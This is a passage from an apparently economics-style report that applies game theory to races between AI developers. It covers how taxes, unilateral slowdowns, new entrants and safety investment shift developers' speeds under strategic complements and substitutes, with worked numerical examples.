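Games with complementarities typically have several strict equilibria, in which any player who deviates alone does worse (Oyama, Takahashi and Hofbauer, 2008). The theorem on extremal equilibria doesn't determine which one developers will choose. If both developers are stopped and a new tax somehow leads each to expect the other to race, their speeds could rise from 0 to 0.94, even though the tax lowers the speed in the fast equilibrium. To rule this out, we need some reason to think that developers stay near the equilibrium they started from, or an argument that selects one equilibrium. Models in which developers have slightly different private information sometimes provide such an argument.

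Even without choosing an equilibrium, we can say that developers won't use speeds outside the range between the slowest and fastest equilibria. With a tax of 0.10, no developer would go faster than 0.90, because that is its best response even to a rival at full speed. Any higher speed is dominated, meaning that some other speed is better whatever the rival does. Once both developers realise this, neither expects a rival above 0.90, so neither goes above 0.87. Repeating this reasoning eliminates every speed except 0. Milgrom and Roberts proved that in any supermodular game, the highest and lowest actions that survive this process are the highest and lowest equilibria.

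They also warned that these bounds can be too wide to help. Without a tax, the lowest and highest equilibria in the example are 0 and 1, so the bounds rule out nothing. The bounds coincide if there is only one equilibrium. In a symmetric race between two developers with smooth best responses, a best-response slope that is always below 1 guarantees this, because each developer then responds less than one for one to changes in its rival's speed.

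The theorem doesn't give the size of the response either. In the fast equilibrium, raising the tax from 0 to 0.05 reduces speed by 0.06, or 1.2 times the direct response. Raising it from 0.09 to 0.095 reduces speed by about 0.03, more than six times the direct response. To predict a jump, we would need to know the shape of the best response near the point where the fast equilibrium disappears, and developers may never have operated there.

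Observers can also misjudge a large response because it takes time to appear. If the tax rises from 0 to 0.10 in one step and each developer responds to the other's latest speed, both speeds are still above 0.75 after 20 rounds and reach 0 only after 38. In the early data, the tax would appear to have slowed development by about a quarter. A developer's own adjustment costs can cause further delay. Dekel, Quah and Sinander (2025) show in *Comparative Statics with Adjustment Costs and the Le Chatelier Principle* that, under general conditions, a decision maker who faces such costs responds at least as much in the long run as in the short run.

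Vives and Vravosinos report that most of these results require only that each player's highest and lowest best responses rise with rivals' actions, so a modeller who can show this directly doesn't need to assume increasing differences. In 2019, Joel Sobel extended the main results to games based on the interval dominance order. Other work extends them to games with private information, several stages or a continuum of players.

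However, complementarity alone predicts little if the modeller can choose which actions count as higher. Echenique (2001), in *A Characterization of Strategic Complementarities*, proved that every game with more than one equilibrium has complementarities under some ordering of the players' actions. Such an ordering may rank fast above slow for one developer and the reverse for another. If both developers then moved "up", one would speed up while the other slowed down.

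## Using logarithms and reversed orders to reveal reinforcing speeds

A race can fail the test for a supermodular game and still behave like one. Milgrom and Roberts give the example of Jennifer Reinganum's 1981 model of a patent race, which becomes supermodular when we replace the payoffs with their logarithms. In other games, we need to change which of a player's actions count as "higher".

### Percentage gains from speed

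Suppose three developers can each go at speed 1 (slow) or 2 (fast), and each one's chance of winning is its share of total speed.

| Rivals | Chance if slow | Chance if fast | Gain | Percentage gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both slow | 33% | 50% | 17 points | 50% |
| Both fast | 20% | 33% | 13 points | 67% |

Going fast adds fewer percentage points to a developer's chance of winning when its rivals are fast than when they are slow, but it raises that chance by a larger proportion. If going fast costs 15 percent of the prize in cash, the developer goes fast only when its rivals are slow. If going fast instead cuts the probability of avoiding catastrophe by 36 percent of its previous value, the developer's chance of winning must rise by at least 56 percent to compensate, so it goes fast only when its rivals do.

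Percentage gains matter in the second case because survival multiplies the prize. If payoffs are positive, taking their logarithms turns percentage changes into differences without changing any best response. Milgrom and Roberts's results therefore hold for the original race if they hold for the race with logarithmic payoffs. When a developer doesn't know its rivals' capabilities, however, taking logarithms can change its best response, because the speed with the highest average payoff may not have the highest average logarithm.

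### Why competition for the prize reinforces speed

The following result is a direct derivation rather than a published theorem about AI races. Let developer $i$'s payoff be

$$U_i=S(x_1,\dots,x_N)\;\delta_i(x_i)\;\Pi\,\frac{f_i(x_i)}{F},\qquad F=\sum_m f_m(x_m),$$

where $S$ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe, $\delta_i$ discounts the prize according to the developer's own arrival date, and $f_i$ is any positive function that increases with speed. Losers get nothing. Taking logarithms gives

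$$\ln U_i=\ln S+\ln\delta_i(x_i)+\ln\Pi+\ln f_i(x_i)-\ln F.$$

Apart from $\ln S$, a rival's speed appears only in $-\ln F$. The derivative of $-\ln F$ with respect to $x_i$ is $-f_i'/F$. Differentiating again with respect to $x_j$ gives

$$\frac{f_i'(x_i)\,f_j'(x_j)}{F^2},$$

which is positive because both functions increase. Competition for the prize therefore makes speeds complements for any number of developers, including unequal ones. The ratio rule is the case $f_i=x_i$, and Gan's logit rule is another. Smoothness isn't necessary either. When developer $i$ speeds up, it adds the same amount to $F$ whatever its rivals do, and this raises $\ln F$ by less if $F$ is already large.

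Adding a constant to $F$ doesn't change the sign, so the result also covers races that may end without a winner. The result also helps explain why the timing of costs mattered in the two patent-race models. In Lee and Wilde's model, where a firm pays until the race ends, the logarithm of the payoff is $\ln(4h-c(h))-\ln(h+b)$, which has a positive cross-partial derivative of $1/(h+b)^2$. In Loury's model, firms pay at the start, so the cost is a separate term and the logarithm doesn't split in this way.

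### Which hazards reinforce speed

Since $S=e^{-H}$, the catastrophe term in the logarithm is $-H$. It adds $-\partial^2H/\partial x_i\partial x_j$ to the prize's contribution to the cross-partial derivative.

| Cumulative hazard | Effect on the response to rivals |
|---|---|
| Sum of separate hazards, $\sum_m h_m(x_m)$ | Neutral |
| Increasing function of the fastest developer's speed | Reinforces |
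| Concave function of total speed | Reinforces |
| Convex function of total speed | Offsets |

Separate hazards are neutral because a developer that speeds up reduces the probability of survival by the same percentage whatever its rivals do. The danger formula in the earlier example, $1-e^{-X/4}$, also comes from an additive hazard, but there rivals slowed down when one developer stopped. The results differ because developers in that example kept their private gain from speed even after a catastrophe. Here a catastrophe destroys that gain too, so greater danger from rivals reduces the benefit and the cost of speed in the same proportion.

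If the hazard depends only on the fastest developer's speed, slower developers can speed up to match the leader without adding to the hazard. Suppose the hazard is 0.2 times the highest speed. A developer that moves from speed 1 to 2 adds nothing if a rival is already at 2, but adds 0.2 if every rival is at 1. So when the leader slows down, the developers behind it have a reason to hold back.

Additive hazards also reinforce speed if the danger lasts only until somebody wins. Suppose developer $m$ achieves a breakthrough at rate $x_m$ and causes a catastrophe at rate $g_m(x_m)$, where $g_m$ is increasing, and the race ends at the first event of either kind. With discount rate $r$, the expected payoff is

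$$U_i=\frac{\Pi x_i}{r+\sum_m[x_m+g_m(x_m)]}.$$

This has the same form as before, with a sum in the denominator that grows with every developer's speed, so speeds are complements.

A convex hazard works against the prize, but may be too weak to reverse its effect. Let the hazard be proportional to $X^k$, where $X$ is total speed, and let the ratio rule decide the winner. The prize contributes $1/X^2$ to the cross-partial derivative and the hazard subtracts $k(k-1)H/X^2$, so speeds are complements when

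$$k(k-1)H<1.$$

With $k=2$, this holds while the probability of catastrophe is below 39 percent. With $k=3$, it holds below 15 percent.

Developers may choose to exceed these limits. If there is no discounting and only the hazard restrains $N$ identical developers, each one's first-order condition is $1/x-1/X=kH/X$. Since $X=Nx$, this gives $H=(N-1)/k$. The next table shows the equilibrium when one of three developers stops entirely.

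| $k$ | Probability of catastrophe before | Change in each rival's speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98% | −63% |
| 1 | 86% | −25% |
| 1.5 | 74% | −6% |
| 2 | 63% | +6% |
| 3 | 49% | +19% |

The switch from slowing down to speeding up comes at $k\approx1.7$. Multiplying the hazard by a constant changes the speeds but none of the numbers in the table, so the argument depends on how quickly danger accelerates rather than how large it is.

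Speeds can become substitutes if the contest disappears. Gan considers an ideal form of open source in which every company publishes its capability findings at once. All companies then arrive together and have the same chance of winning, while the hazard and the arrival date depend only on their average research share. Every company wants the same average, so if one does less research, the others gain by making up the difference exactly, if they have enough computing power. In Gan's baseline, this average is only 0.06 percent, so open source slows the race, but a small further cut by one company would not slow it more.

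### What developers have left to lose

The probabilities in the table are high partly because losing developers get nothing, so developers have little reason to protect the world in which they lose. If losers keep a business worth $B$, the prize term becomes $\ln(B+\Pi p_i)$, and the result no longer holds in general. But Gan's condition for complements among equal developers, $\Pi/B>N(N-2)$, applies to any increasing $f_i$, not just the logit rule. The derivative of the prize term with respect to $x_i$ is $(f_i'/f_i)\,q(p_i)$, where $q$ is the function from Gan's model, and a rival's speed affects this derivative only through $p_i$.

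A developer may also suffer harm $d$ in a catastrophe, beyond losing its business and the chance of a prize. Without discounting, its payoff is

$$S(B+\Pi p_i)-(1-S)d=S(B+d+\Pi p_i)-d.$$

The final $-d$ doesn't affect the developer's choice, so it behaves as if it kept a business worth $B+d$. Even if $B=0$, the speeds of three equal developers are local substitutes when hazards are additive and $d$ exceeds a third of the prize. A developer that fears catastrophe in itself is more cautious, but it may also be more likely to speed up when a rival slows down.

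### Cash costs and the parallel with Cournot competition

The result also fails with cash costs, as the first example showed. If suppliers instead took a percentage of the developer's winnings, and that percentage depended only on the developer's own speed, the share the developer kept would multiply its payoff and drop out of the comparison.

Cournot competition, in which firms choose quantities and the total determines the price, has the same structure. Let firm $i$ produce $q_i$, and let $P(Q)$ be the price when total output is $Q$. Without production costs, the logarithm of profit is $\ln q_i+\ln P(Q)$, so its cross-partial derivative is the second derivative of $\ln P$. Quantities are substitutes if $P$ is log-concave, meaning that $\ln P$ is concave, and complements if $P$ is log-convex. Linear demand is log-concave, while demand with constant elasticity is log-convex. Amir's *Cournot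 Oligopoly and the Theory of Supermodular Games* (1996) gives conditions under which Cournot competition is log-supermodular without reversing the order on any firm's quantities. It also explains why economists regard falling best responses as typical when production is costly.

Vives and Vravosinos cite Amir and Lambson (2000) for extending lattice methods to the entry of new firms. In a symmetric market without production costs, entry makes each firm produce less if $P$ is log-concave and more if it is log-convex.

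This applies to a race if $z_i=f_i(x_i)$ is treated as output, with total $Z$. Each unit of $z_i$ earns a "price" of $\Pi/Z$, which is log-convex. With a cash cost of $c$ per unit, the margin $\Pi/Z-c$ is log-convex only while total spending $cZ$ is below half of the prize. If cash costs are the only restraint, $N$ equal developers together spend a fraction $(N-1)/N$ of the prize in equilibrium. Two developers spend half, so a small change in one's speed has no first-order effect on the other's. Three spend two thirds, so their speeds are substitutes.

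The log-concave half of the Cournot argument holds for any increasing cost function. If $P$ is log-concave, higher output by rivals lowers both a firm's revenue and the percentage by which it can raise that revenue by producing more. An expansion that raises revenue enough to cover its cost when rivals produce a lot therefore also does so when they produce less. In a race, a sufficiently convex hazard can make the survival-adjusted price $\Pi e^{-H(Z)}/Z$ log-concave. Cash costs that rise with speed then cannot turn substitutes into complements, although in the log-convex case they can turn complements into substitutes.

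### Reversing one developer's order

If two developers' speeds are substitutes, we can treat developer 2's action as restraint, $-x_2$, and keep developer 1's action as speed. More speed by developer 1 then raises developer 2's gain from restraint, and more restraint by developer 2 raises developer 1's gain from speed, so the race is supermodular in these actions. Vives and Vravosinos credit this device to Vives (1990), in *Nash equilibrium with strategic complementarities*. The device applies to Cournot duopolies with many kinds of demand and any continuous cost function.

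The highest equilibrium in the new order has developer 1 at its fastest equilibrium speed and developer 2 at its slowest. A tax on developer 1 alone moves both extremal equilibria down, so in each of them developer 1 goes no faster and developer 2 goes no slower. If each developer prefers a slower rival, they disagree about which equilibrium is best.

Milgrom and Roberts describe a similar conflict between two oil firms with neighbouring tracts. If one drills early, the other can wait to see whether the first finds oil. The game becomes supermodular when more early drilling counts as a higher action for one firm and a lower action for the other. Each firm prefers the equilibrium in which its neighbour drills early most often. Two AI developers might likewise each want the other to be first to try a training method with unknown dangers.

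The theorem doesn't determine how a tax on both developers changes their speeds, because the tax directly lowers developer 1's speed and raises developer 2's restraint, which are opposite directions in the new order. Suppose developer 1's best response is $3-0.5x_2$ and developer 2's is $5-1.5x_1$, so both choose a speed of 2. A tax that lowers each best response by 0.1 slows developer 1 to 1.8, but developer 2 speeds up to 2.2, so total speed doesn't change.

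When plans cover several periods, whether a game is supermodular can depend on how we order the plans. Milgrom and Roberts's arms race over time is supermodular if we order plans by the stock of arms in each period, but not if we order them by new investment. A larger stock this year makes a larger stock next year cheaper to reach, but buying more this year can reduce the need to buy next year. For developers that accumulate chips, this suggests comparing plans by installed computing power rather than annual purchases.

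### Why a third developer matters

Reversing orders doesn't generally work with three developers whose speeds are all substitutes. Each developer's action can be defined as either speed or restraint, so at least two developers must have the same kind of action, and their actions remain substitutes. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare accordingly limit the reversal to duopoly in their linear Cournot example.

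Rivals can then respond in different directions. Suppose developer 1 commits to reducing its speed by 1. With the other rival's speed held fixed, this raises developer 2's best response by 0.8 and developer 3's by 0.1. Developers 2 and 3 also each slow by 0.5 for every unit by which the other speeds up. In the new equilibrium, developer 2 is faster by 1.0 and developer 3 is slower by 0.4. Developer 3 barely competes with developer 1, so developer 2's acceleration affects it more than developer 1's restraint does.

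If the developers form two blocs, with speeds that are complements or independent within each bloc and substitutes between blocs, we can again reverse the order, this time for everyone in one bloc. For three developers whose speeds all interact, this requires either no pair or exactly two pairs to be substitutes. Both members of a pair must also respond to each other in the same direction.

For example, companies in the same country might match one another's speed to keep their customers, while faster foreign companies discourage them from racing. A tax on every company in one country would then never speed up that country's companies or slow down the foreign ones in either extremal equilibrium. If speeds within each country are strategic substitutes instead, this conclusion fails unless something else unites the companies. For instance, if each government could set one speed for all its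 companies, each country would become a single player and the two-player result would apply.

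## When rivals' speeds offset one another

When three developers' speeds are all substitutes and one developer makes a commitment, one of its rivals may speed up while the other slows down. The change in total speed is often easier to predict. Total speed matters for policy because danger depends on it in many models, but a fall in total speed may not reduce risk if some developers create more danger per unit of speed than others.

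### Speeds consistent with a given total

In an aggregative game, each player's payoff depends only on its own action and a single total of everyone's actions. The first race in this report is an example, because the probability of catastrophe depended on total speed. The total can also be a sum of transformed speeds. Written in logarithms, Gan's race is effectively aggregative in this sense, because rivals' speeds affect a developer's choice only through the sum that determines the odds of winning.

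Suppose three developers share a market in which each unit of speed earns $12-X$, where $X$ is their total speed. A developer $i$ that chooses speed $x_i$ then gets a payoff of $x_i(12-X)$. If its rivals' speeds add up to $Y$, its best response is $(12-Y)/2$. In equilibrium, all three choose a speed of 3, so the total is 9.

In 1970 the economist Reinhard Selten introduced another way to find this equilibrium. We ask what speed a developer must be choosing if the total is $X$ and it is responding optimally to its rivals. *Aggregate comparative statics* (Acemoglu and Jensen, 2013) calls this speed the backward reply. Here $Y=X-x_i$, so the backward reply is $12-X$.

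| Total | Each developer's backward reply | Sum of the three |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 12 |
| 9 | 3 | 9 |
| 10 | 2 | 6 |

The speeds implied by a total add up to that total only when it is 9, with each developer at a speed of 3. If developer 1 commits to a speed of 1, the total must satisfy $1+2(12-X)=X$, which gives about 8.33. The other two developers each speed up to about 3.67. Developer 1 has slowed by 2 and its rivals have together sped up by about 1.33, offsetting two thirds of its slowdown.

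### How much restraint rivals offset

Suppose more generally that each of $m$ identical rivals slows by $\beta$ when the others' total rises by 1. When one developer slows down, the rivals together offset a fraction

$$\frac{m\beta}{1+(m-1)\beta}$$

of the cut.

| Number of rivals | Offset if $\beta=0.2$ | Offset if $\beta=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 50% |
| 2 | 33% | 67% |
| 4 | 50% | 80% |
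| 9 | 69% | 90% |

In a race with many competitors, rivals can undo most of one competitor's cut in speed even though each of them barely changes its own. With nine rivals and $\beta=0.5$, each speeds up by only a tenth of the cut, so together they offset nine tenths of it. An observer watching any one rival might conclude that it had ignored the commitment to slow down.

A developer that slows down alone also lowers its own payoff. In the three-developer example, developer 1's payoff falls from 9 to 3.67, while each rival's rises from 9 to 13.4. A common ceiling of 2.33 would impose the same total cut of 2, but no developer would speed up to offset it. Total speed would fall to 7 instead of 8.33, and each developer's payoff would rise to 11.7.

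### When the total rises

The offset is smaller than the original cut whenever $\beta$ is below 1. But a developer can speed up by more than its rival slowed down if each increase in speed makes the next one cheaper, perhaps because the developer can spread the cost of its data centres over more research.

Suppose developers 1 and 3 have the same payoffs as before, but developer 2's payoff is $x_2(8.4-X)+0.6x_2^2$, so its best response is $10.5-1.25Y$. All three still choose a speed of 3 in the only equilibrium. If developer 1 commits to a speed of 1, the outcome is quite different.

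| | Developer 1 | Developer 2 | Developer 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No commitment | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Commitment, original payoffs | 1 | 3.67 | 3.67 | 8.33 |
| Commitment, developer 2 has cheaper extra speed | 1 | 6.33 | 2.33 | 9.67 |

Developer 2 speeds up so much that developer 3 slows down, and the total rises. If the developers take turns responding to one another, they settle at these speeds both before and after the commitment, so the result doesn't depend on an unstable equilibrium.

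A rival's slowdown can also raise total speed when a developer is choosing between two options. Suppose the developer is deciding whether to start a large training run that would add 5 to its speed. If the rival slows by 1, and that is just enough to make the run worthwhile, total speed rises by 4.

### Conditions under which the total falls

Knowing that speeds are substitutes is therefore not enough to tell whether the total rises or falls. Corchón (1993) showed in *Comparative Statics for Market Games* that this knowledge implies little, because any set of continuous, strictly decreasing responses to the rivals' total can be the best responses of profit-maximising firms facing linear demand, with suitable cost functions.

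Corchón therefore added a condition called strong concavity. Let $T_i(x_i,X)$ be developer $i$'s marginal payoff from speed, including the effect of its own speed on the total. Strong concavity means that $T_i$ falls when either $x_i$ or $X$ rises and the other is held fixed. The original example satisfies this condition, since $T_i=12-X-x_i$. The second example violates it, because developer 2's marginal payoff, $8.4-X+0.2x_2$, rises with $x_2$ when $X$ is held fixed.

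Under strong concavity, when developer 1 slows down, the total falls and every rival speeds up. If the total didn't fall, no rival would have a reason to go faster than before, since its marginal payoff at its old speed would be no higher. But with developer 1 slower and nobody else faster, the total would have to fall, which is a contradiction. The total therefore falls, which raises each rival's marginal payoff at its old speed and makes it speed up.

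Corchón avoided assumptions about how players adjust. This is useful because even the original example can fail to settle when it starts out of equilibrium. If all three developers start at 3.1 and respond simultaneously to one another's latest speeds, they move to 2.9, then back to 3.1, and so on forever.

Acemoglu and Jensen separated the two parts of Corchón's result. If speeds are substitutes in an aggregative game, anything that lowers one developer's gain from speed lowers its fastest and slowest equilibrium speeds and raises the corresponding totals of its rivals' speeds. Their result does not require smooth or concave payoffs, and it covers developers that choose whether to start a large training run. It does not show whether the rivals speed up by more than the first developer slows down.

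Their second result does give the direction in which the total moves, even when speeds are not substitutes. It requires smooth payoffs with a single peak in a developer's own speed, and a condition they call uniform local solvability, under which raising $x_i$ while holding $X$ fixed must lower $T_i$ wherever $T_i=0$. This is the first half of strong concavity, needed only at points that satisfy the first-order condition. Each developer then has at most one positive speed consistent with any given total, and this speed changes continuously with the total. When one developer commits to slow down, the sum of the backward replies falls at every total, so the highest and lowest equilibrium totals cannot rise. In the example with cheaper extra speed, by contrast, developer 2 has no backward reply at a total below 8.4 and two at a total of 9.

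This result settles part of the disagreement between the two danger formulas at the start of the report. Developers there received a private gain $g(x_i)$ and lost $L$ in a catastrophe with probability $D(X)$, so

$$T_i=g'(x_i)-L\,D'(X).$$

With $X$ held fixed, this falls as $x_i$ rises whenever the private gain has diminishing returns, whatever the shape of $D$. So as long as each developer's payoff has a single peak, the direction of the change in total speed does not depend on the shape of $D$, although the direction of the rivals' response does. When the first developer stopped, total speed fell to 1.0 under the first formula and 0.6 under the second.

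The result also covers many contests in which developers pay for speed in cash. Acemoglu and Jensen show that it holds if each developer's cost function is at least as curved as the function that converts its speed into its chance of winning. For example, suppose three developers compete for a prize of 13.5 under the ratio rule, and each unit of speed costs 1. All three again choose a speed of 3. If one commits to a speed of 1, the others speed up to 3.32 and the total falls from 9 to 7.63. The total also falls when the developers are unequal, though a leader and a laggard may then respond in opposite directions.

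### New developers and policies that affect everyone

Suppose engineers leave one of the three developers in the original example and found a fourth with the same payoff function. Each of the four then chooses a speed of 2.4. The three original developers slow from a combined 9 to 7.2, but total speed rises to 9.6.

Acemoglu and Jensen prove that when another developer enters the race, the existing developers' combined speed falls if speeds are substitutes, and the total speed of all developers rises under uniform local solvability. Under strong concavity, each existing developer slows down. Corchón gives an example of firms with sharply falling marginal costs in which entry instead lowers the total.

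Under substitutes, rivals' responses partly offset the direct effect of a policy that affects every developer equally. Suppose a tax of 1 per unit of speed applies to all three original developers. Each would slow by 0.5 if its rivals stayed at 3, but because they slow down too, it slows by only 0.25. Under complements, the rivals' responses amplified the tax's effect.

If the policy affects developers unequally, some may speed up. Suppose a government taxes electricity at 0.5 per unit, and the three developers use 1, 3 and 4 units of electricity per unit of speed.

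| Electricity per unit of speed | Change if rivals' speeds were fixed | Further change due to rivals | New speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.25 | +0.75 | 3.5 |
| 3 | −0.75 | +0.25 | 2.5 |
| 4 | −1.00 | 0 | 2.0 |

The tax lowers total speed from 9 to 8, but the most efficient developer speeds up and its payoff rises from 9 to 12.25, so it would gain from supporting the tax. Corchón proves that under strong concavity, a policy that lowers every player's marginal payoff always lowers the total, but individual actions can still rise. In a similar example with two firms, the efficient firm produces more when an input becomes more expensive if its competitor uses more than twice as much of that input per unit of output.

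To predict that each developer slows down, we need to compare the two middle columns. *Monotone comparative statics for games with strategic substitutes* (Roy and Sabarwal, 2010) gives conditions under which every player's equilibrium action moves in the expected direction. These conditions ensure that the indirect effect, through rivals' responses, does not dominate the policy's direct effect. The most efficient developer fails this test because the indirect effect on it is three times the direct one.

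### When the action is safety

Offsetting can also weaken policies that promote safety. In Acemoglu and Jensen's analysis of public goods, people contribute less in total when the government provides more, as long as each person would spend part of any extra income on private consumption. An AI company may likewise do less safety work if another company does more.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy 2026) models this for a company that provides a language model to several competing firms. The provider first chooses how much to invest in safety, then bargains with each firm over access fees. The firms then choose their own safety investments and finally compete for customers. Investment means collecting and training on safety data. The model covers accidents such as toxic output or unqualified advice, but not catastrophic risks.

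Let $n$ be the provider's investment, measured so that $n=1$ means no additional training, and let $k$ be a firm's own investment. The safety level of the firm's system is $k+n^\rho$, where $\rho$ is between 0 and 1 because the provider's data are less relevant to the firm's particular tasks. The firm's expected accident cost per unit of output is $b/(k+n^\rho)^\beta$, where $b$ measures how costly accidents are and $\beta$ now measures how quickly safety data reduce them. Using an approximation for small changes in costs, Tsoy finds that the firm minimises

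$$\frac{Ab}{(k+n^\rho)^\beta}+\lambda k,$$

where $A$ is the sensitivity of its profit to its unit cost and $\lambda$ is the price of its own safety investment. The solution is

$$k^*=\max(0,\;k_m-n^\rho),\qquad k_m=\left(\frac{\beta bA}{\lambda}\right)^{1/(1+\beta)}.$$

The firm therefore aims for a safety level of $k_m$ and buys whatever the provider has not supplied. The next table uses $\rho=0.5$ and a target of 10.

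| Provider's investment $n$ | Provider's contribution $n^\rho$ | Firm's investment | Cumulative safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| 25 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 100 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 400 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

Tsoy finds that cumulative safety never falls when the provider invests more, but it rises only once the provider's contribution exceeds the firm's target. Up to that point, the firm's cuts exactly offset the provider's contribution, so the provider's work saves the firm money without making its system safer.

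The direction of this result doesn't depend on Tsoy's formula for accident costs. Let $y$ be cumulative safety and $z$ the provider's contribution. A firm that can buy any amount of safety at a constant price chooses $y$ from all levels of at least $z$. A higher $z$ raises this set in the strong set order without changing how the firm ranks the remaining levels, so by Milgrom and Shannon's theorem the best $y$ never falls. The best $y$ also never falls if each further unit of safety costs the firm more than the last.

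Safety supplied by a provider can reduce cumulative safety if the firm has to buy its own safety in large blocks. Suppose accidents cost a firm 10, 7, 5.5 and 4.5 at safety levels of 0, 1, 2 and 3, and that it can hire a safety team that adds 2 levels and costs 4. Without help from the provider, the firm hires the team, because $5.5+4$ is less than 10. If the provider supplies one level, the firm does not hire the team, because 7 is less than $4.5+4$, and cumulative safety falls from 2 to 1.

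In Tsoy's model, the provider's work benefits every firm, so its return to investing grows with the number of firms. With enough firms, it may do all the safety work itself. It may still invest less than would maximise the industry's total profit, because it recovers only part of the benefit through access fees. Competition, however, leads the firms to invest more than would maximise that profit.

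Offsetting also affects which regulation works. If a regulator sets a minimum for the provider's investment but the provider's contribution stays below the firms' target, the firms invest less and their systems are no safer. A minimum safety level for the firms' finished systems raises safety once it exceeds the level they would otherwise reach, though a very strict minimum could make them stop using the model. While the firms are still investing, a subsidy that lowers $\lambda$ raises their target and makes their systems safer. A small subsidy to the provider would mostly replace work the firms were already doing.

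## When the leader and the laggard respond in opposite directions

In some races, one developer responds to a rival's slowdown by slowing down too, while the other responds by speeding up. This is normal when two developers compete for a prize and pay for speed in cash. In these races, we can't tell how a rival will respond to restraint without knowing which of the two is ahead.

### The favourite and the underdog

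Let two developers choose speeds $x$ and $y$. The first wins with probability $x/(x+y)$, values the prize at $V$ and pays 1 per unit of speed, so its payoff is $Vx/(x+y)-x$. Extra speed raises its chance of winning at the rate $y/(x+y)^2$. Differentiating this with respect to $y$ gives the cross-partial derivative

$$\frac{x-y}{(x+y)^3},$$

which is positive if the first developer is faster and negative if it is slower. The second developer's cross-partial is the same expression with the opposite sign. Speeds are therefore complements for the developer that is ahead and substitutes for the one behind. Dixit (1987), in *Strategic Behavior in Contests*, called them the favourite and the underdog, and studied what each would do if it could commit to a level of effort first.

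A developer at a given speed gains most from going slightly faster when its rival is equally fast. The leader therefore gains more from extra speed when the laggard speeds up and narrows the gap, while the laggard gains less when the leader speeds up and widens it.

This pattern depends on the cash cost. Under the same ratio rule, speeds were strategic complements for every developer when their only restraint was a shared risk of catastrophe.

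### Who commits decides the response

Suppose the prize is worth 4 to the leader and 1 to the laggard, perhaps because the leader has more customers. The leader's best response is $2\sqrt{y}-y$ and the laggard's is $\sqrt{x}-x$, or zero when the expression is negative. In equilibrium, the leader wins with probability 80 percent.

| | Leader's speed | Laggard's speed | Total | Leader's payoff | Laggard's payoff |
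|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No commitment | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 2.56 | 0.04 |
| Leader commits to 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 2.04 | 0.16 |
| Laggard commits to 0.09 | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.60 | 2.89 | 0.06 |

If the leader cuts its speed, the laggard speeds up and offsets part of the cut, but if the laggard cuts its speed, the leader slows down too. A cut of 0.07 by the laggard therefore lowers total speed by as much as a cut of 0.28 by the leader. The laggard also gains from making its cut, while the leader loses a fifth of its payoff by making its own.

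If the laggard could commit to any speed, it would choose about 0.06, and the leader would slow to 0.44. If the leader could commit, it would choose a speed of 1, the laggard would give up, and total speed would rise to 1. Dixit found more generally that, compared with an equilibrium without commitment, the favourite commits to more effort and the underdog to less. *Favorites and Underdogs* (Shogren and Baik, 1992) reports that favourites who moved first in a laboratory contest also committed to more effort. A leader that volunteers to slow down must therefore have some reason outside this model, such as fear of a catastrophe.

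The laggard's response reverses if the leader cuts its speed far enough to fall behind.

| Leader's committed speed | Laggard's speed | Laggard's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 0.16 | 20% |
| 0.36 | 0.24 | 40% |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 0.09 | 0.21 | 70% |
| 0.04 | 0.16 | 80% |
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

As the leader slows down, the laggard speeds up until both are at 0.25. If the leader slows further, the laggard becomes the favourite and so slows down too, returning to its original speed when the leader reaches 0.04.

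A lemma in *Monotone comparative statics in games with non-monotonic best-replies* (Gama and Rietzke, 2019) implies that this last threshold doesn't depend on the laggard's prize or costs. Under the ratio rule, a developer choosing between two speeds gains most from the faster one when its rival's speed is the geometric mean of the two. So if we observe a laggard at 0.16 and a leader at 0.64, the laggard never ends up slower when the leader cuts to a speed above 0.04, and never ends up faster when the leader cuts to a speed below 0.04. More generally, a leader $k$ times as fast as the laggard has to cut its speed below $1/k$ of the laggard's original speed before the laggard slows down from that speed.

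### Contests with other kinds of luck

In another common type of contest, only the difference between the speeds matters. The first developer wins if its lead $x-y$ exceeds a random shock that represents luck. Let $G$ be the probability distribution of the shock and $g$ its density, which is symmetric around zero and has a single peak there. The first developer's chance of winning is then $G(x-y)$, and its cross-partial derivative is $-g'(x-y)$. Since $g$ rises to the left of zero and falls to the right, the cross-partial is positive when the first developer leads and negative when it trails.

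For example, suppose luck can be worth up to 3 units of speed in either direction, and its probability density falls linearly from 1/3 at zero to 0 at 3 units either way. If the leader is 2 units faster, a small increase in either developer's speed raises that developer's chance of winning at a rate of 11 percentage points per unit. If the gap narrows to 1 unit, the rate doubles to 22 points for both, whether the leader slowed down or the laggard sped up.

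Kirkegaard (2024), in *Log-Supermodular Contests*, extends Dixit's result to a large family of contests between two competitors. In an AI race, this means each developer's effort determines the probability distribution of its product's quality, and the best product wins. The ratio rule belongs to this family because it describes developers that use effort to make independent attempts and keep the best one. The developers can value the prize differently and have different costs, but they must have the same kind of technology. The main condition is that raising a developer's existing effort increases the effect of further effort on the chance of exceeding a given quality level proportionally more, or reduces it proportionally less, when that level is higher. Most distributions economists use satisfy this condition.

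Even in simple cases, the leader and the laggard may not respond in opposite directions. Suppose two developers with speeds $x$ and $y$ each make one attempt, which succeeds with probability equal to the developer's speed, and a coin toss decides the winner if both succeed or both fail. The first developer's chance of winning is $1/2+(x-y)/2$, so neither developer responds to the other.

It can also reverse if laggards learn from leaders. Sorokin and Matros (2026), in *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests*, study a contest in which the first player wins with probability

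$$\frac12+(x-y)\big[c-b(x+y)+axy\big],$$

as long as this is between 0 and 1. The cross-partial derivative is $2a(x-y)$. If $a$ is positive, the leader and laggard respond as in Dixit's contest. If $a$ is negative, extra effort by the leader makes the laggard's effort more effective. Sorokin and Matros associate this case with weak patent protection, when knowledge spreads through imitation, reverse engineering and employees who change jobs. The laggard then slows down if the leader does, but the leader speeds up if the laggard slows down.

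The ratio rule excludes this second case by assumption. A modeller who uses it to predict that laggards will exploit a leader's restraint has therefore assumed that laggards don't learn much from the leader.

### The one-half threshold

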